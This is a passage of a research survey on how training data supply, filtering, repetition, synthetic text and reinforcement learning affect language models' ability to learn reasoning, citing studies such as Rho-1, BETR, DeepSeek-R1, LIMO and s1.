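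A good page may still contain many tokens that don't help a model learn, such as a street number or an arbitrary choice between two synonyms. *Rho-1* (2024) selects individual tokens to train on. A reference model trained on good text scores each token, and the new model learns mainly from tokens on which its loss is much higher than the reference model's. Both models predict a street number poorly, so the method leaves it out. It keeps a calculation step that the reference model can predict but the new model can't. The new model still processes the whole page, so it has the context for the tokens it learns from.

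In the experiments, this worked for maths and for general text, which fits the earlier observation that the noise seems to come mostly from a minority of surprising tokens. Ideally, selecting tokens would remove that noise without losing any occasions to learn, so the trade-off in the first table would disappear. But the new model can learn only what the reference model can predict. If the reference model has never learned a rare kind of inference, the selection would discard examples of it as noise.

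Microsoft's phi models, trained on text selected or machine-written to resemble textbooks, scored unusually well for their size. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a 7-billion-parameter version of Phi-3 scored 69.9% on MMLU, higher than Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model. Critics objected that the training data may have included test questions or text very like them. Outsiders cannot easily check because Microsoft did not publish the corpus.

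Leakage doesn't explain the gains from filtering in general. When Li and colleagues removed the passages in their corpus that overlapped with MMLU questions and retrained the model, its score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%, though their search could have missed reworded questions. A filter can still favour text that suits the tests without containing any of the questions, and this milder objection is harder to dismiss. A model trained on pages that BETR selected for their resemblance to ten common tests scored 66.5 on those tests, compared with 64.8 for a model trained using Li and colleagues' filter. On 39 other tests, the BETR model scored lower, 44.2 compared with 46.3.

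### Does code help with other kinds of reasoning?

Code is a special case of mixing sources. Programs spell out every step, and code stood out in Ruis and colleagues' study of influential documents. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared two 2.6-billion-parameter models with the same design, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text mixed with code. The model trained with code did better on most of the reasoning tasks, most of which did not involve programming. But the two models came from separate projects with different corpora, so code was not the only difference between them.

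*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) lists other work linking code to better reasoning and to keeping track of objects through a story. Such results are hard to interpret because a model trains on less language if code replaces ordinary text, and on more data overall if code is added to it. The paper's experiments therefore include both mixtures.

Pages that merely look like code are a poor substitute for ordinary text. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, selecting web pages for their similarity to GitHub files lowered the average score from 56.0 to 52.3. Selecting pages similar to a collection of maths exercises instead raised it to 60.4. The score mostly measured knowledge and common sense, so it is weak evidence about the reasoning tasks on which code seemed to help. Still, a developer who wants broad ability can't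 assume that the most explicitly logical text is best.

### Can a model learn to ignore junk?

A model may not need clean text if it can tell which text to ignore. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) studied this in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* using biographies of invented people, which let them count the facts a model had stored. With enough training, a model could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. They then added junk biographies of so many other people that each person appeared at most 0.2 times on average, too rarely to be worth remembering. With the junk added, the model stored far fewer facts about the people in the original biographies.

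Marking the useful documents with a token that showed their source recovered much of the loss. Marking the junk instead also worked, but Allen-Zhu and Li doubt this is practical because junk comes from many websites and has no single label.

The likely reason is that, without markers, the model cannot distinguish biographies worth remembering from junk. It learns from both, and the junk keeps changing the parameters that hold useful facts. A marker lets the model respond differently to the two kinds from the first word, so it can learn not to rely on the same parameters for both. The junk then does less damage even though it is still in the corpus. For a rare skill, this would reduce the noise without removing any examples of the skill. However, the experiment tested memory for facts, and reasoning might not recover in the same way.

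Large models seem able to do some of this sorting without labels. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, added two kinds of junk to a web sample of 670 million tokens: strings of made-up words, and web pages with their words in random order. Both harmed a model with 15 million parameters. With 330 million parameters, the made-up words did less harm. Most of the models given shuffled pages eventually did better than the model without them, even when there was more junk than ordinary text. A shuffled page about France still shows that "Paris" and "France" are related.

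The advantage disappeared on the first token of a document, where the model had no evidence of whether the text was shuffled. This supports the idea that junk is harmless because the model can recognise it. Mohri and colleagues also prove a simplified version of the result for a small linear network. If the inputs for different tasks are easy to tell apart, a network with room for all the tasks loses no performance by also learning the junk, while a smaller one loses some. Huang and colleagues give a very similar account of how small models lose rare skills.

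### How strict should a filter be?

Lowering FineWeb-Edu's threshold from 3 to 2 would keep 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). The better threshold may depend on how much compute the developer has. A small training run needs only the best pages, while a large one would use them up and produce a model better able to learn from lower-quality pages.

The BETR experiments support this. Keeping 3% of the corpus was best below 10^21 FLOP, 10% was best around 10^22, and 30% was the predicted best beyond 10^23. The fitted rule is

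$$\text{best percentage to keep} = 4\times10^{-5}\; C^{0.25}$$

where C is training compute in FLOP. If it continued to hold, it would recommend keeping everything at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP (own arithmetic), roughly the scale of GPT-4. "Everything" here means a corpus that had already gone through the simpler steps, and the largest runs behind the fit used under 10^22 FLOP.

The trend is disputed. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear relation between compute and the best filtering strictness after accounting for random variation between runs, and attributes the difference to extrapolation. Li and colleagues found that corpora that were better for small models were usually better for larger ones too, but they compared filtering methods rather than degrees of strictness.

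Mohri and colleagues compared a raw, unfiltered sample with five filtered versions of it, which kept between 2% and 50% of the tokens, and trained each model for as many passes as improved it. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the raw text eventually gave the lowest loss. The smallest model did better with most of the filters throughout.

By the test above, this counts against noise as a lasting obstacle. If it were one, a good enough filter would have kept its lead at every size. But the result is about average loss on well-written text, which could fall even if the models don't learn a rare skill. The strictest filter also left only about 14 million tokens (own arithmetic), so those models were trained repeatedly on a very small corpus.

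The result has little bearing on current practice. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger samples and projected that training on the whole 240-trillion-token archive would beat training on text selected by a standard filter at about 10^30 FLOP, which is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs today. For now, developers have more text than they have the compute to train on. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pool of 16.2 trillion tokens, which the team filtered more strictly because it far exceeded their compute budget. They also saved the most difficult text for the later stages of training. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that tightened as training went on, keeping the top 50% of text by educational value and then the top 35%. Such a schedule gives the model some of the variety of a broad corpus before training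 concentrates on the best pages.

Villalobos and colleagues expected only modest gains from better data selection. Later results suggest they were too cautious about the cost of training, since cutting compute nearly fivefold saves as much as several years of falling chip prices. They still seem to be right about the supply of text. FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens, each worth about nine of FineWeb's on MMLU, are equivalent to about 12 trillion, which is less than the 15 trillion they came from. BETR kept 10% of its corpus and made each token worth about 2.2 unfiltered ones, which leaves the equivalent of 22% of the original (own arithmetic). A developer who has run out of web pages therefore can't get more out of them by filtering more strictly, unless the discarded pages were making the model worse.

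## How far can repetition and machine-written text stretch the supply?

Developers who have used all the good text can train on it again or have a model write more, and both are already common. How much either helps a model reason depends on whether the model lacked practice, variety or information.

### What is another pass worth?

To find the value of each further epoch, or full pass through a corpus, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters. They assume that a model picks up a fixed fraction of a text's information each time it trains on it, so each repetition is worth about 6% less than the one before. If a developer repeats a corpus of U unique tokens R times after the first pass, the training is worth as much as one pass through D′ tokens of fresh text:

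$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

R* is a constant, fitted at 15.4. Four epochs repeat the text three times, so for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens D′ is 10 + 10 × 15.4 × (1 − 0.823), or about 37 trillion tokens (own arithmetic from the formula). The model has processed 40 trillion, so little is lost. By the same formula, the loss grows with further epochs.

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens |
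|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 4 | 40 trillion | 37 trillion |
| 8 | 80 trillion | 66 trillion |
| 16 | 160 trillion | 106 trillion |
| 40 | 400 trillion | 152 trillion |
| no limit | no limit | 164 trillion |

A direct comparison supports the figure for four epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that trained once on 178 billion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the stock of text by up to 5 to allow for repetition. By this formula, a fivefold increase would take between five and six epochs.

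The formula overestimates the value of repeated text over many epochs. It assumes that extra passes never do harm, and Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs that broke this assumption when they fitted it. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided the problem by comparing each repeated run with measured results for fresh text. They worked mainly with models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens, which agrees with the earlier result. But the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five epochs when models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. Under the 2023 formula, this would happen after roughly 25 epochs (own arithmetic). In about a quarter of the cases where Chai and Xiong could check, the repeated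 run did worse than a single pass through the same text.

Larger models also tolerate less repetition if the corpus stays the same size. With a billion unique tokens, the loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the corpus grew in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs barely changed. If the web stopped growing, a developer who kept enlarging models would therefore be able to usefully repeat its text fewer times.

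The order of repetition matters too. Models did much worse when they trained on one piece of the corpus several times in a row before moving to the next. They probably forgot the early pieces while training on later ones, as Huang and colleagues' models seem to have done in the gaps between examples.

### Does repetition help with rare skills?

These measurements are of average loss, and repetition may do less for a rare skill. In the simple model of gradient noise introduced earlier, one pass through U tokens gives a signal of pUs and noise of σ√U. On the next pass, the same tokens push the parameters in roughly the same directions, so the leftover noise grows as fast as the signal. After E epochs,

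$$\text{signal} = E\,p\,U s \qquad\qquad \text{noise} = E\,\sigma\sqrt{U}$$

E cancels, so the signal exceeds the noise only if U is larger than (σ/sp)². With fresh text, the noise would have grown only by a factor of √E (own derivation, assuming the pushes hardly change between passes). If noise keeps a model from learning a skill, training on the same text again does not help.

Repetition can help a great deal if the model only needs more practice. Wang and colleagues' model learned to chain two facts only after more than 1,100 passes through its training set, but its examples were varied enough that the rule was easier to store than the answers. When Raventós and colleagues gave a model too few different tasks, extra training on them made it worse at new ones. Repetition may therefore help a model learn a rule that the corpus illustrates in thousands of ways, but it probably won't help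 with a proof technique that appears in three papers.

### Repeating part of a corpus

Text can also repeat within a single pass over the training data. Software licences and well-known passages appear on thousands of pages, and deduplication misses some of the copies. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from this repetition in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, using models of 34 million to 344 million parameters. In every run with repetition, 90% of the training tokens came from documents that appeared once and 10% from a small pool of documents that appeared many times. They varied the size of the pool, from many documents repeated a few times to a few documents repeated thousands of times.

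An intermediate amount of repetition did the most harm. For the largest model, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times. The model then did only as well as one trained without repetition on 67% of the compute. The repeated tokens had used only 10% of the compute, so leaving them out would have produced a better model with less compute (own inference).

Chudnovsky and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off between memorising and generalising, and they reproduced it in a simple statistical model that doesn't involve language. A large pool repeated a few times is almost like fresh text, and a tiny pool takes little capacity to memorise. A medium-sized pool is small enough to memorise, but memorising it takes up capacity the model needs for other things. Smaller models lost less, 19% to 26% of their compute in the worst case. As models grew, the worst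 case moved towards larger pools and fewer repetitions.

The loss rose by only 1% to 4%, though the damage looks much larger when expressed as compute. Nobody has run the experiment on a model as large as those developers now release.

### Getting more out of each pass

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. They used 200 million tokens of web text, about 150 million words. With ordinary settings, training for more epochs and adding parameters eventually made the models worse, and the best loss the models could reach was 3.75 nats.

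Two changes lowered it. The first was much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising and had also helped Wang and colleagues' model learn its rule sooner. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With this change, loss kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

The second change, called ensembling, was to train several models separately on the same text and average their predictions. Three 300-million-parameter models together did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that when several features of a text would each allow a good prediction, a model tends to learn to use one of them, and separately trained models learn to use different ones. With both changes, the estimated limit was 3.17.

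Ordinary training would need 2.29 times as much text to match the first limit and 5.17 times as much to match the second. Both limits are extrapolations to infinitely large models or ensembles. The best ensemble the researchers actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text. The advantage was about the same on corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the researchers predict that it will persist on larger ones, but 1.6 billion tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of what Llama 3 trained on.

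To test reasoning, Kim and colleagues took a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on 4 billion tokens from a maths corpus of 73 billion. With the usual settings, it averaged 30.6% on three maths tests. Smaller batches and repeated passes raised this to 35.8%, and an ensemble of eight such models scored 40.6%. A single model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold saving in text. That somewhat overstates the benefit of their method, because smaller batches alone accounted for almost four of the ten points gained, and the 73-billion-token model was trained without them. The result is still good evidence that ordinary training misses a lot of what a model could learn from a maths corpus.

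The studies of repetition sound as if they contradict each other, but they repeat different things and compare the result with different alternatives.

| Study | What repeats | Largest model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | the whole corpus | 8.7 billion parameters | fresh text, same compute |
| Chai and Xiong | mostly the whole corpus | 2 billion | fresh text, and one pass through the same text |
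| Kim and colleagues | the whole corpus, with strong weight decay | 1.4 billion, in ensembles of five | the best ordinary training on the same text |
| Chudnovsky and colleagues | a small pool that supplies 10% of the tokens | 344 million | no repetition, same compute |

A developer with a limited corpus can expect about four epochs on it to work almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. The gain from further epochs depends on how the developer trains the model, and repeating a few documents hundreds of times is likely to harm the model.

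### Rewriting pages

Machine-written training text, or synthetic data, ranges from light edits of a web page to text written without a source page. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained small language models, with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters, to rewrite web pages while staying close to the original. They rewarded a rewrite if another model judged it clearer than the original and it kept the meaning, the structure and roughly the length.

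In the main experiments, half of the final corpus was good human text and half was rewritten text. Models given only the human half trained on it about four times, while models given both halves trained on the mixture about twice (own arithmetic), so the experiments compare rewriting with repetition. The table gives the results with the smaller rewriter, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

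| Model size | All 22 tests | Common-sense reasoning | Symbolic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 19.0 → 21.7 | 23.6 → 27.4 | 14.5 → 17.8 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.6 → 29.7 | 32.3 → 36.5 | 19.8 → 19.2 |
| 2.8 billion | 35.4 → 36.7 | 41.5 → 43.7 | 19.3 → 20.2 |

Rewriting helped models of every size tested, but the larger ones gained little or nothing on symbolic problems, the tests closest to logical reasoning. Yu and Xiong say their method makes human text go two to three times as far, meaning that they could add one or two rewritten tokens for each good human one and still improve the model. In another comparison, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did better than one whose human text came from a pool of pages four times as large.

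An earlier method, ReWire, has a 70-billion-parameter model reason about each page before rewriting it. It produced about half the improvement, and Yu and Xiong found that its rewrites left out many more of the original's main points. A powerful rewriter can therefore lose more than it adds when it strays from the page.

### Generating new text

A model can also write training text without a source page, such as the textbook-style exercises used to train Microsoft's phi models. Morishita and colleagues instead used an ordinary program to write proofs.

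In a stricter test, Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters generate text without a prompt, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens of human text. The new model outperformed the first and matched the estimated limit for a single model trained on the human text alone, a level that ordinary training would need 2.29 times as much text to reach. When an ensemble of eight models generated the text, a single model trained on the mixture retained 83% of the ensemble's advantage. The newly trained models also did better on tests of school science and physical common sense, but those tests need little multi-step reasoning.

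### Writing down the missing steps

A third approach keeps the page as it is and adds the reasoning its author left out, so the model can learn one step at a time.

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, split web pages about maths into short passages and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write out the background knowledge and reasoning steps behind each one. They then continued pretraining a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the passages and the added thoughts. Half of the time the thoughts came before the passage, so that the model would learn to use reasoning to predict text. The other half of the time they came after it, so that the model would learn to work out the reasoning from the text.

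The model scored 5.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, after training on the raw pages and 25.4% after training on pages with added thoughts. Step-by-step paraphrases of the same material gave 19.4%, so rewriting in a more explicit style accounted for more than two thirds of the gain (own arithmetic). The comparison holds the amount of text fixed, so it doesn't measure how many more raw pages would have produced the same score. Since the model barely improved on raw pages, the number could be very large.

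*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) also added thinking to its training text, but used general text instead of maths pages. It trained on up to 100 billion tokens and reports gains at several model sizes, the largest on reasoning tests. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a teacher model inserts thoughts wherever they fit in a passage, without changing the original words.

### Where does the new information come from?

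GPT-4o-mini could explain those maths pages because it had already learned maths from an enormous corpus of its own. Training a smaller model on its output transfers some of that knowledge, so the smaller model needs less text, but the total needed to train both models is no lower. Gwern's doubt was about the first model to learn to reason, which had no earlier reasoning model to generate its training text.

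The same objection applies in part to rewriting. The smaller of Yu and Xiong's rewriters came from the OLMo 2 family, and its first training stage alone used 4 trillion tokens, over 500 times the 7.2 billion tokens of good human text in their smaller experiments (own arithmetic). But some of the gain came from people's own facts and arguments, which the rewriter recovered from badly written pages. It worked on a pool of 72 billion tokens, nine tenths of which the quality filter would have thrown away.

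A fair test requires a model to improve without help from a stronger one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the teacher was the same size as the student and had seen the same 200 million tokens. The student can gain from the teacher's text without violating the data processing inequality, the information-theory result that processing data can't add information about its source. The inequality limits what the text contains, not how much a particular training run extracts. The student starts from different random values, learns features that the teacher missed, and combines them with what it learns from the teacher's text, much as an ensemble does.

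Ruan and colleagues gave the 1.1-billion-parameter model a small number of examples, then had it write its own thoughts. The model produced several candidates for each passage, and the procedure favoured those that fitted the passage best. They trained the model on the result, had the improved model write new thoughts, and repeated the cycle. The score on MATH rose over at least three rounds, and choosing among more candidates helped. The passage provides a partial check on the thoughts, because a good explanation makes the next sentence easier to predict.

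Machine-written text is unusually well suited to teaching reasoning. If a corpus contains the premises and the rules, a model can derive the conclusions and write them out using only computing power, whereas it cannot work out the height of a mountain that the corpus never mentions. However, any wrong steps the model writes also become training text. A program that checks the answers can catch many of them, and developers now rely on such checks in reinforcement learning.

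### What is model collapse?

If models write more of the text that later models train on, errors can build up. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues showed that models degrade quickly when each one trains on its predecessor's output, a decline researchers call model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to the gradual loss of information about the original data.

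Suppose that one kind of argument appears exactly once in the human text that trains the first model. This model then writes a corpus of the same size, which replaces the human text in training a second model. Even if the first model has learned the argument's frequency perfectly, its writing is a random sample. The argument will appear once on average, but there is a 37% chance that it won't appear at all. In that case, neither the second model nor any later one can learn it. After ten such rounds, the chance that it has disappeared is 84%. An argument that started with 100 appearances would almost certainly survive (own arithmetic).

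Real models lose rare material faster than this. Satharasi and Iyengar (2025), in *Future of AI Models*, explain that machine-written samples contain too much common material and too little rare material, so each generation of models is more skewed than the last. If difficult kinds of inference are rare in ordinary text, they would be among the first things lost, even though the prose might stay fluent.

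The example depends on throwing the human text away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur if the machine-written text accumulates alongside the human text. The original argument in the example would then remain in every later corpus. Developers do roughly this, since they have no reason to delete the human text they have collected.

Machine-written text can do harm even when the human text is kept. If ten machine-written corpora, each the size of the human one, are added to it, an argument that has disappeared from the models' output becomes eleven times rarer in the combined text. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a model trained on too much accumulated synthetic text doesn't collapse, but it does worse than one trained only on real data. Quality control matters too. The successful experiments with rewriting and added thoughts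 all started from human pages, which keeps the output tied to material that the models might not have produced by themselves.

### How much of the web have machines written?

Developers can choose how much synthetic text to make, but they have less control over how much they collect from the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran AI-detection software on the pages and corrected for its errors, using the snapshots from before 2022 to estimate how often it wrongly flags human writing.

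In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. At that rate it would reach half of all pages in late 2029 (own arithmetic). These figures count pages rather than tokens, and include pages where a model only revised a person's writing.

Satharasi and Iyengar cite a finding that 74% of newly published pages contain AI-generated material. This is consistent with the 24% figure because most pages in a crawl are not new, but it suggests that the overall share is rising.

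Machine-written text is spread unevenly, in a way that helps developers. Its share was 11.6% on the few hundred sites that the rest of the web links to most, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected sites. The share was also much lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones. Developers could therefore remove a lot of machine-written text, without having to identify it, by favouring well-connected sites. They can also still use Common Crawl's older snapshots, from before machine-written text became common. So the supply of human text isn't shrinking much, but a growing share of the text added to the web each year is shaped by earlier models.

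It is unclear whether this makes reasoning harder to learn. A model's explanation of how to solve an equation may include more of the intermediate steps than a person's, but thousands of pages that explain it the same way add little variety.

### What can a learner do with a child's share of words?

People learn to reason from far fewer words than language models train on. A child hears or reads on the order of 100 million words while growing up, or about 130 million tokens. Llama 3 trained on more than 100,000 times as many tokens (own arithmetic).

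The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train the best model they can within such a limit. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out this year's rules, with one track for 100 million words and one for 10 million. Entrants may train on the text up to ten times and use as much computing power as they like. The best model in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), which learns how to split words into tokens while it trains, got these results from 100 million words.

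| Test | Guessing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (which of two sentences is grammatical) | 50% | 78.2% |
| COMPS (which thing has a given property) | 50% | 57.8% |
| EWoK (basic knowledge of the world) | 50% | 55.4% |
| Entity tracking (where things are after a series of moves) | 20% | 22.3% |

The model has learned a lot of grammar and hardly anything else. Entity tracking is the closest of the four to reasoning, and most children could do it long before they had heard 100 million words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) warns that this test and EWoK seem to be noisy, but a large ability would show up despite the noise. The result also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models need little text to learn grammar and much more to learn common sense.

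The entries that do best tend to change how the model learns. The winner of one track in 2025 learned by guessing hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide was adjusted during training. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team also had its model predict each word's pronunciation. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) makes a similar case for diffusion models, which learn to fill in words hidden at random throughout a text. Each pass hides different words, so repeating the text may stay useful for longer.

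Gwern argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that sensory experience doesn't explain the gap between children and models. Children see, hear and touch things for years, and counted in raw bits, this input could rival the trillions of tokens in a model's corpus. But Gwern says most of it is redundant, because one moment looks almost exactly like the last, and a picture can be reduced to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. He adds that training on images as well as text has not much changed how fast models improve with scale, and that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems).

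A rough calculation supports his first point. A person who took in a completely new picture every waking second until age 18, at 300 tokens per picture, would take in about 110 billion tokens, less than 1% of Llama 3's corpus. But that is more than 800 times as many tokens as the child gets from words (own arithmetic), so the senses could still supply most of what a child learns from. The evidence from blindness and deafness shows only that a person can do without one particular sense, not that anyone can learn from text alone. A blind child still learns from handling objects and talking to people.

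Gwern also doubts that children learn from less data because they choose what to explore, since they often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times. He doubts that the human brain has a better design, since it looks much like a scaled-up version of other primates' brains. He proposes instead that the brain is enormous for the amount of data it gets and changes its connections in large steps, which keeps it from memorising and pushes it towards general rules, though he labels this idea "unlikely". Kim and colleagues' experiments, on a corpus not much larger than a child's, give it a little support. Once they had suppressed memorising, models with 140 times the usual number of parameters for their data still improved as they grew. But the improvement was levelling off, and a fivefold reduction in the data needed is tiny compared with the gap between a model and a child.

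The k/p estimate of the text needed to learn a skill divides k, the number of occasions needed to learn it, by p, how often the text calls for it. The value of k depends on the learner rather than the text, and it can be very small for people, who have bodies, families and evolved brains. After filtering, the indexed web alone holds at least 390,000 times as much text as a child gets (own arithmetic). If learning to reason took more than that, the training method would be at least as responsible for the shortage as the supply of text.

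## What did reinforcement learning change?

In 2024, developers began to follow pretraining with another large stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and each adjustment makes the rewarded attempts more likely. When a program can check the answers, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It uses problems and a checker, but hardly any new human writing. A model therefore has to learn less from text than Gwern supposed. It must learn enough for some of its attempts to succeed, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further.

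### How a model learns from checked answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure in detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek had pretrained its base model, DeepSeek-V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens. It then trained that model on maths, code, science and logic problems to produce R1-Zero. For each problem, training worked as follows.

1. The model writes 16 solutions, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
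2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, it runs the solution on test cases. (A separate reward covers the required layout.)
3. The software compares each solution's reward with the average for the group of 16.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in better-than-average solutions more likely and those in the others less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once.

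The strength of the push for solution i depends on

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where r_i is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, each right one gets a push of +1.73 and each wrong one a push of -0.58 (own arithmetic, leaving out the layout reward). If all 16 are wrong, their rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem.

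The method therefore depends on what the model can already do. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, 81% of groups contain at least one correct solution. If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, only 1.6% do (own arithmetic). The method can't improve a model that never succeeds, however many problems its developers have.

Above that level, reinforcement learning avoids two of the difficulties with ordinary text. A rare skill may come up once in 100 million tokens of web text, but developers can choose training problems that all require it. The model also writes out the intermediate steps that published solutions leave out. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that imitating human solutions can hold a model back, because those solutions often omit reflection and checking.

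Reinforcement learning used very little human text. DeepSeek lists about 80,000 reasoning problems, although the number of training steps implies about 208,000. The listed maths, science and logic problems come to about 13 million tokens, less than a millionth of the pretraining corpus. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million solutions during training. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, the model produced about 27 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the size of the pretraining corpus (own arithmetic).

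On the 2024 AIME competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. It reached 86.7% when researchers took the most common answer from 16 attempts. Its solutions grew longer and it went back over its steps more often, although nobody had trained it on examples of this after pretraining. Accuracy also jumped late in training when DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length to about 65,000 tokens.

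R1-Zero is an imperfect test of what a model can learn from human writing, because its base model had probably been trained on a good deal of worked reasoning, some of it by other models, before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek says it pretrained the base model only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and the corpus included a lot of maths and code.

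### A thousand examples, or one

Other teams soon reported large gains from far less data. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family to imitate 817 worked solutions. They started with tens of millions of problems, discarded those that existing models solved easily, and picked solutions that explained and checked their steps. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained the same model to imitate reasoning written by Google's Gemini for 1,000 problems. Neither team used rewards. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, did use rewards, but trained a small Qwen2.5 model specialised in maths on a single problem.

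| Study | Extra training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 817 worked solutions | AIME 2024 | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 worked solutions | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 problem, with rewards | MATH500 | 36.0% | 73.6% |

The first two rows have different starting scores for the same model. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap is about three problems, and the teams also sampled the answers differently.

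This training probably taught the model little mathematics. The model improved even though an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions in *s1* to be correct. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples added little, while training on 1,000 chosen at random did much worse. More data can help, since a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained to imitate 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on AIME, but that was only about 16 points higher than the *s1* model with 800 times as many examples.

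*s1* also drew attention because its model improved when the researchers made it reason for longer, partly by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes this trend mainly to cutting answers short at the lower length settings, and finds it in models without the special training too. Most of the gain on AIME is unaffected by this criticism, because the model scored 50.0% without any control over length.

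In their main example, Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single problem, about the wind pressure on a sail. Before this training, the model usually got every step right except the last, a cube root, for which it gave 12.7 in 58% of its attempts. The answer key had 12.8, which is less accurate, so the training rewarded a slightly wrong answer. The model still became much better at other kinds of maths, and its score on MATH500 was the same as after training on 1,209 problems. In another run, the researchers rewarded only more varied output, not correct answers, and the score still rose by 27.4 points. They suspect that with some problems, most of the gain comes from learning to present answers in the expected format.

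The model can't have learned geometry and number theory from one problem about a sail, so it had probably learned them in pretraining and rarely used them well. Ye and colleagues tested this by training an older Qwen model on the same 817 solutions. The older model had the same size and design but a worse pretraining corpus, particularly in maths and code. It reached 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer one. Both models had received other training between pretraining and this experiment, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not the whole 47-point gap on AIME.

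If this reading is right, the 817 solutions don't reduce the total amount of text needed, because their effect depends on earlier pretraining. Ye and colleagues point out that Llama 3's corpus contained 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning alone, about twice the size of Llama 2's entire training set.

### Does practice add new abilities?

The same question arises for reinforcement learning on many problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training by giving them many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is q,

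$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 3.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A (own arithmetic).

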